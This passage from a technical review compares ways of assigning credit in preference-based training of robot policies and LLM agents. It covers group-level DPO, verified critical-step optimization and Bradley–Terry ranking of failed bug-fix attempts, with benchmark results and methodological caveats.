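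The local relations alone did badly. The scores often moved in the right direction, but they varied by only 0.002 within an attempt, which left almost no reward to learn from. Even the best version was unreliable. It gave a lower score after an unrecovered setback in only 54% of unseen comparisons, compared with 42% with elapsed time alone.

The result doesn't show how a reward model that sums its step rewards, like the one from 2017, would have done, because the preference output was separate from the progress scores, as in Robometer. Every pair set a success against a failure, so the test didn't include close choices between different flaws. Results also varied a lot between the five runs per task, so the 17-point difference in average success is about 2.4 standard errors. All five runs used the same copy of each reward model.

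Two differences may explain why this seems to conflict with Robometer's results, where comparisons helped considerably. Liang and colleagues mainly measured whether final rewards ranked whole attempts correctly, which the comparisons teach directly, although they also found faster policy learning on two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. The comparison version in *Event2Reward* also lacked the reversed videos that had helped Robometer most.

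Nie and colleagues used the full method to train real robot arms for 30 minutes per task. Average success was 60% on three precise insertion tasks, compared with 38% for Robometer, and 90% on three easier manipulation tasks, compared with 82% for Robometer.

Both methods, like the progress curves that people draw, are unlikely to reflect the knocked bottle. Clip B would probably count as a clean success, so its elapsed-time labels would keep rising during the collision.

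### When a reply is no longer a single step

Preference training for chatbots largely avoids the credit assignment problem by treating a whole reply as one step. The conversation so far is the state, the reply is the action, and a person compares two replies to the same prompt. A reply can still be mixed in quality, for example if it gives the right answer but invents a source, but the person judges the reply as a unit and training rewards it as one.

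The same difficulty arises when a language model works as an agent. It may search the web, open pages, run code and read the results dozens of times before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Each action is a step, and the agent has to learn which steps to change.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that needs no separate reward model, shows what happens if the comparison still covers everything. It trains the policy $\pi$ on a preferred trajectory and a rejected one with the loss

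$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(a^+_t \mid s^+_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+_t \mid s^+_t)} - \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(a^-_t \mid s^-_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-_t \mid s^-_t)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed earlier copy of the policy, $\beta$ now sets how strongly the loss responds to departures from that copy, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. As with a reward model that adds up its steps, training pushes equally on every action's log-probability. An agent that does 29 steps well and misreads a table on the thirtieth gets the same push away from all 30.

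### Comparing groups of steps

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, apply the DPO loss to three sizes of comparison at once. GPT-4o supplies demonstrations, and a smaller agent first learns to imitate them. The agent's own attempts then provide the worse side of each pair:

- For whole trajectories, a complete demonstration competes with a complete attempt that earned a lower task reward.
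- For "steps", the agent takes over partway through a demonstration and finishes the task. The loss compares everything that follows, so it doesn't isolate a single action.
- For groups, GPT-4o divides the demonstration into subtasks, such as finding an object, and the agent tries the same number of steps from the same starting point.

Of these, group comparisons help most with mixed-quality segments. For the cup robot, one group would start with the cup already in the gripper, so the comparison between placing the cup and dropping it would leave out the clean reach that came before both.

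Gao and colleagues tested the method on household tasks in a text world, shopping on a simulated website and database queries. With a seven-billion-parameter model, imitation alone gave an average score of 60.9. An earlier method based on whole trajectories reached 63.5, one based on steps reached 63.8, and the combined method reached 67.3. Removing the group comparisons lowered the score more than removing either of the other two kinds.

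Dividing the demonstrations at sensible points helped but wasn't essential, since dividing each one into three equal parts regardless of content still gave a score of 65.2. Training order also helped. The method starts by comparing short groups that differ greatly in quality, then adds longer groups and ones closer in quality. Without this schedule, the score in a separate test fell from 67.8 to 65.3, so finer comparisons don't explain the whole improvement.

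To judge how close the two groups in a pair are, the method has the agent attempt the rest of the task five times from the end of each group and averages the results. If each attempt either succeeds or fails, that average has a standard error of up to 0.22, which is large when the two groups are nearly equal.

### Finding a step that changes the outcome

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, look for individual actions that make the difference between failure and success. They start from an agent's failed attempts:

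1. At each step, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, suggests five alternative actions.
2. The same model scores the original action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. A step becomes a candidate if the original scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
3. The agent takes a high-scoring alternative and continues on its own to the end.
4. If it now succeeds, the system records a preference for that alternative over the original action.

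The agent then trains on these pairs with DPO. Both actions in a pair follow the same history, so training doesn't penalize earlier good steps for the failure. In clip A, this would contrast the loose grip with a better one without penalizing the clean reach.

The starting agent, an eight-billion-parameter model, correctly answered 35.9% of 103 research questions from the GAIA benchmark. Training raised this to 49.5%, or about 14 more questions. A method that compared whole trajectories reached 38.9%, as did one that relied on model scores at every step. On a second benchmark of 100 search tasks, training raised the score from 23 to 29.

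Checking the outcome was important. The agent reached only 43.6% with the 4,126 pairs produced without that check, while 671 checked pairs were enough. Li and colleagues say their method supervises only 16% of trajectory steps, but 671 is also 16% of 4,126, so the figure may be the share of candidate pairs that passed the check.

Part of the improvement came from the stronger model. When both sides of each pair came from the agent itself, accuracy was 42.7%, about halfway between the starting point and the best result. Over repeated rounds of training, the whole-trajectory method's performance on the easiest test questions first improved, then fell below its starting level. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the method penalising every step of a failed attempt, including the good ones.

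But a successful alternative doesn't prove that the original action was at fault, because the agent behaves partly at random and the procedure doesn't rerun the original action. Suppose the agent would succeed from some point 30% of the time whatever it did next. If it tried five alternatives, at least one would succeed 83% of the time, and the system would record a critical step where there was none. The scores reduce this risk by excluding original actions that already look good. Rerunning the original action as often as the alternatives would be a better check.

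### Ranking attempts with the same outcome

Some recent work still compares whole trajectories. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains software agents to fix bugs in real code, using automatic tests to decide whether each fix works. The agent tries each bug several times and learns from the differences in reward between attempts. When every attempt fails, they all get zero reward, and the agent learns nothing.

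But failed attempts can differ a great deal. One may find the right file and make a plausible change, while another never finds the file. Wu and colleagues have the agent's own model compare such attempts in pairs. For the comparison, the model is given a correct fix that the agent doesn't see while working. It picks the better attempt and rates the preference as slight, clear or strong. A weighted Bradley–Terry model turns these ratings into a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15. A passing attempt gets a reward of 1, so no failed attempt can score higher.

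For example, suppose four failed attempts receive rewards of 0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15. If each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average of the other three, the best attempt has an advantage of 0.20 and the worst has −0.20. Without the ranking, all four advantages would be zero.

On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, this raised the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter model from 32.1% to 34.7% and that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 34.4% to 35.5%. These gains are small, and the error margins come only from repeated tests of the trained agents, so they don't include variation between training runs. Random bonuses of the same size did not produce the same improvement, which suggests that the rankings contained useful information.

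This method is designed to compare attempts with the same test results, so many of its pairs are probably more like clips A and B than the success–failure pairs in the other studies are. It still gives every action in an attempt the same credit.

### Who decides which behaviour is better

None of these five projects trained on new answers from people about which of two attempts they preferred. The comparisons came from other sources:

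| Work | What the comparison covers | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Whole videos | Mostly recorded outcomes, instructions and video editing, with some human scores for partial success |
| Nie and colleagues, full method | Moments within an attempt | Events marked by people and an AI model |
| Nie and colleagues, comparison test | Whole trajectories | Task outcomes |
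| Gao and colleagues | Trajectories, continuations and groups | GPT-4o's demonstrations set against the agent's attempts, with task outcomes as a check |
| Li and colleagues | Single actions | Task outcomes, after an AI model has proposed and scored alternatives |
| Wu and colleagues | Whole trajectories with the same test result | The agent's own model |

Task outcomes reflect human preferences only to the extent that the definition of success includes them. If the test checks only that the cup is on the shelf, clip B succeeds and clip A fails. The method of Li and colleagues would look for a better action in A but never examine B, because it starts from failures.

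The human judgements in this table are mostly about progress. Annotators for *Event2Reward* judged whether the robot had lost progress, and the partial-success scores in Robometer's data measure how much of a task a robot completed. People who agree on these judgements could still disagree about whether a dropped cup is worse than a fallen bottle.

A model's rankings could in principle cover that kind of question, but they depend on the model's instructions and need to be checked against people's choices. A higher success rate shows that the rankings helped the agent pass tests, but programmers might still have ranked the attempts differently.

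Wu and colleagues did write instructions for comparing successful attempts by whether the agent made a targeted fix and avoided unnecessary changes. This is the closest any of these systems comes to covering the case of the bottle. They switched these comparisons off in their main experiments because ranking only the failures worked about as well or better and took less computation. But they measured performance by how often the agent passed the tests, which doesn't penalize unnecessary changes in an attempt that passes.
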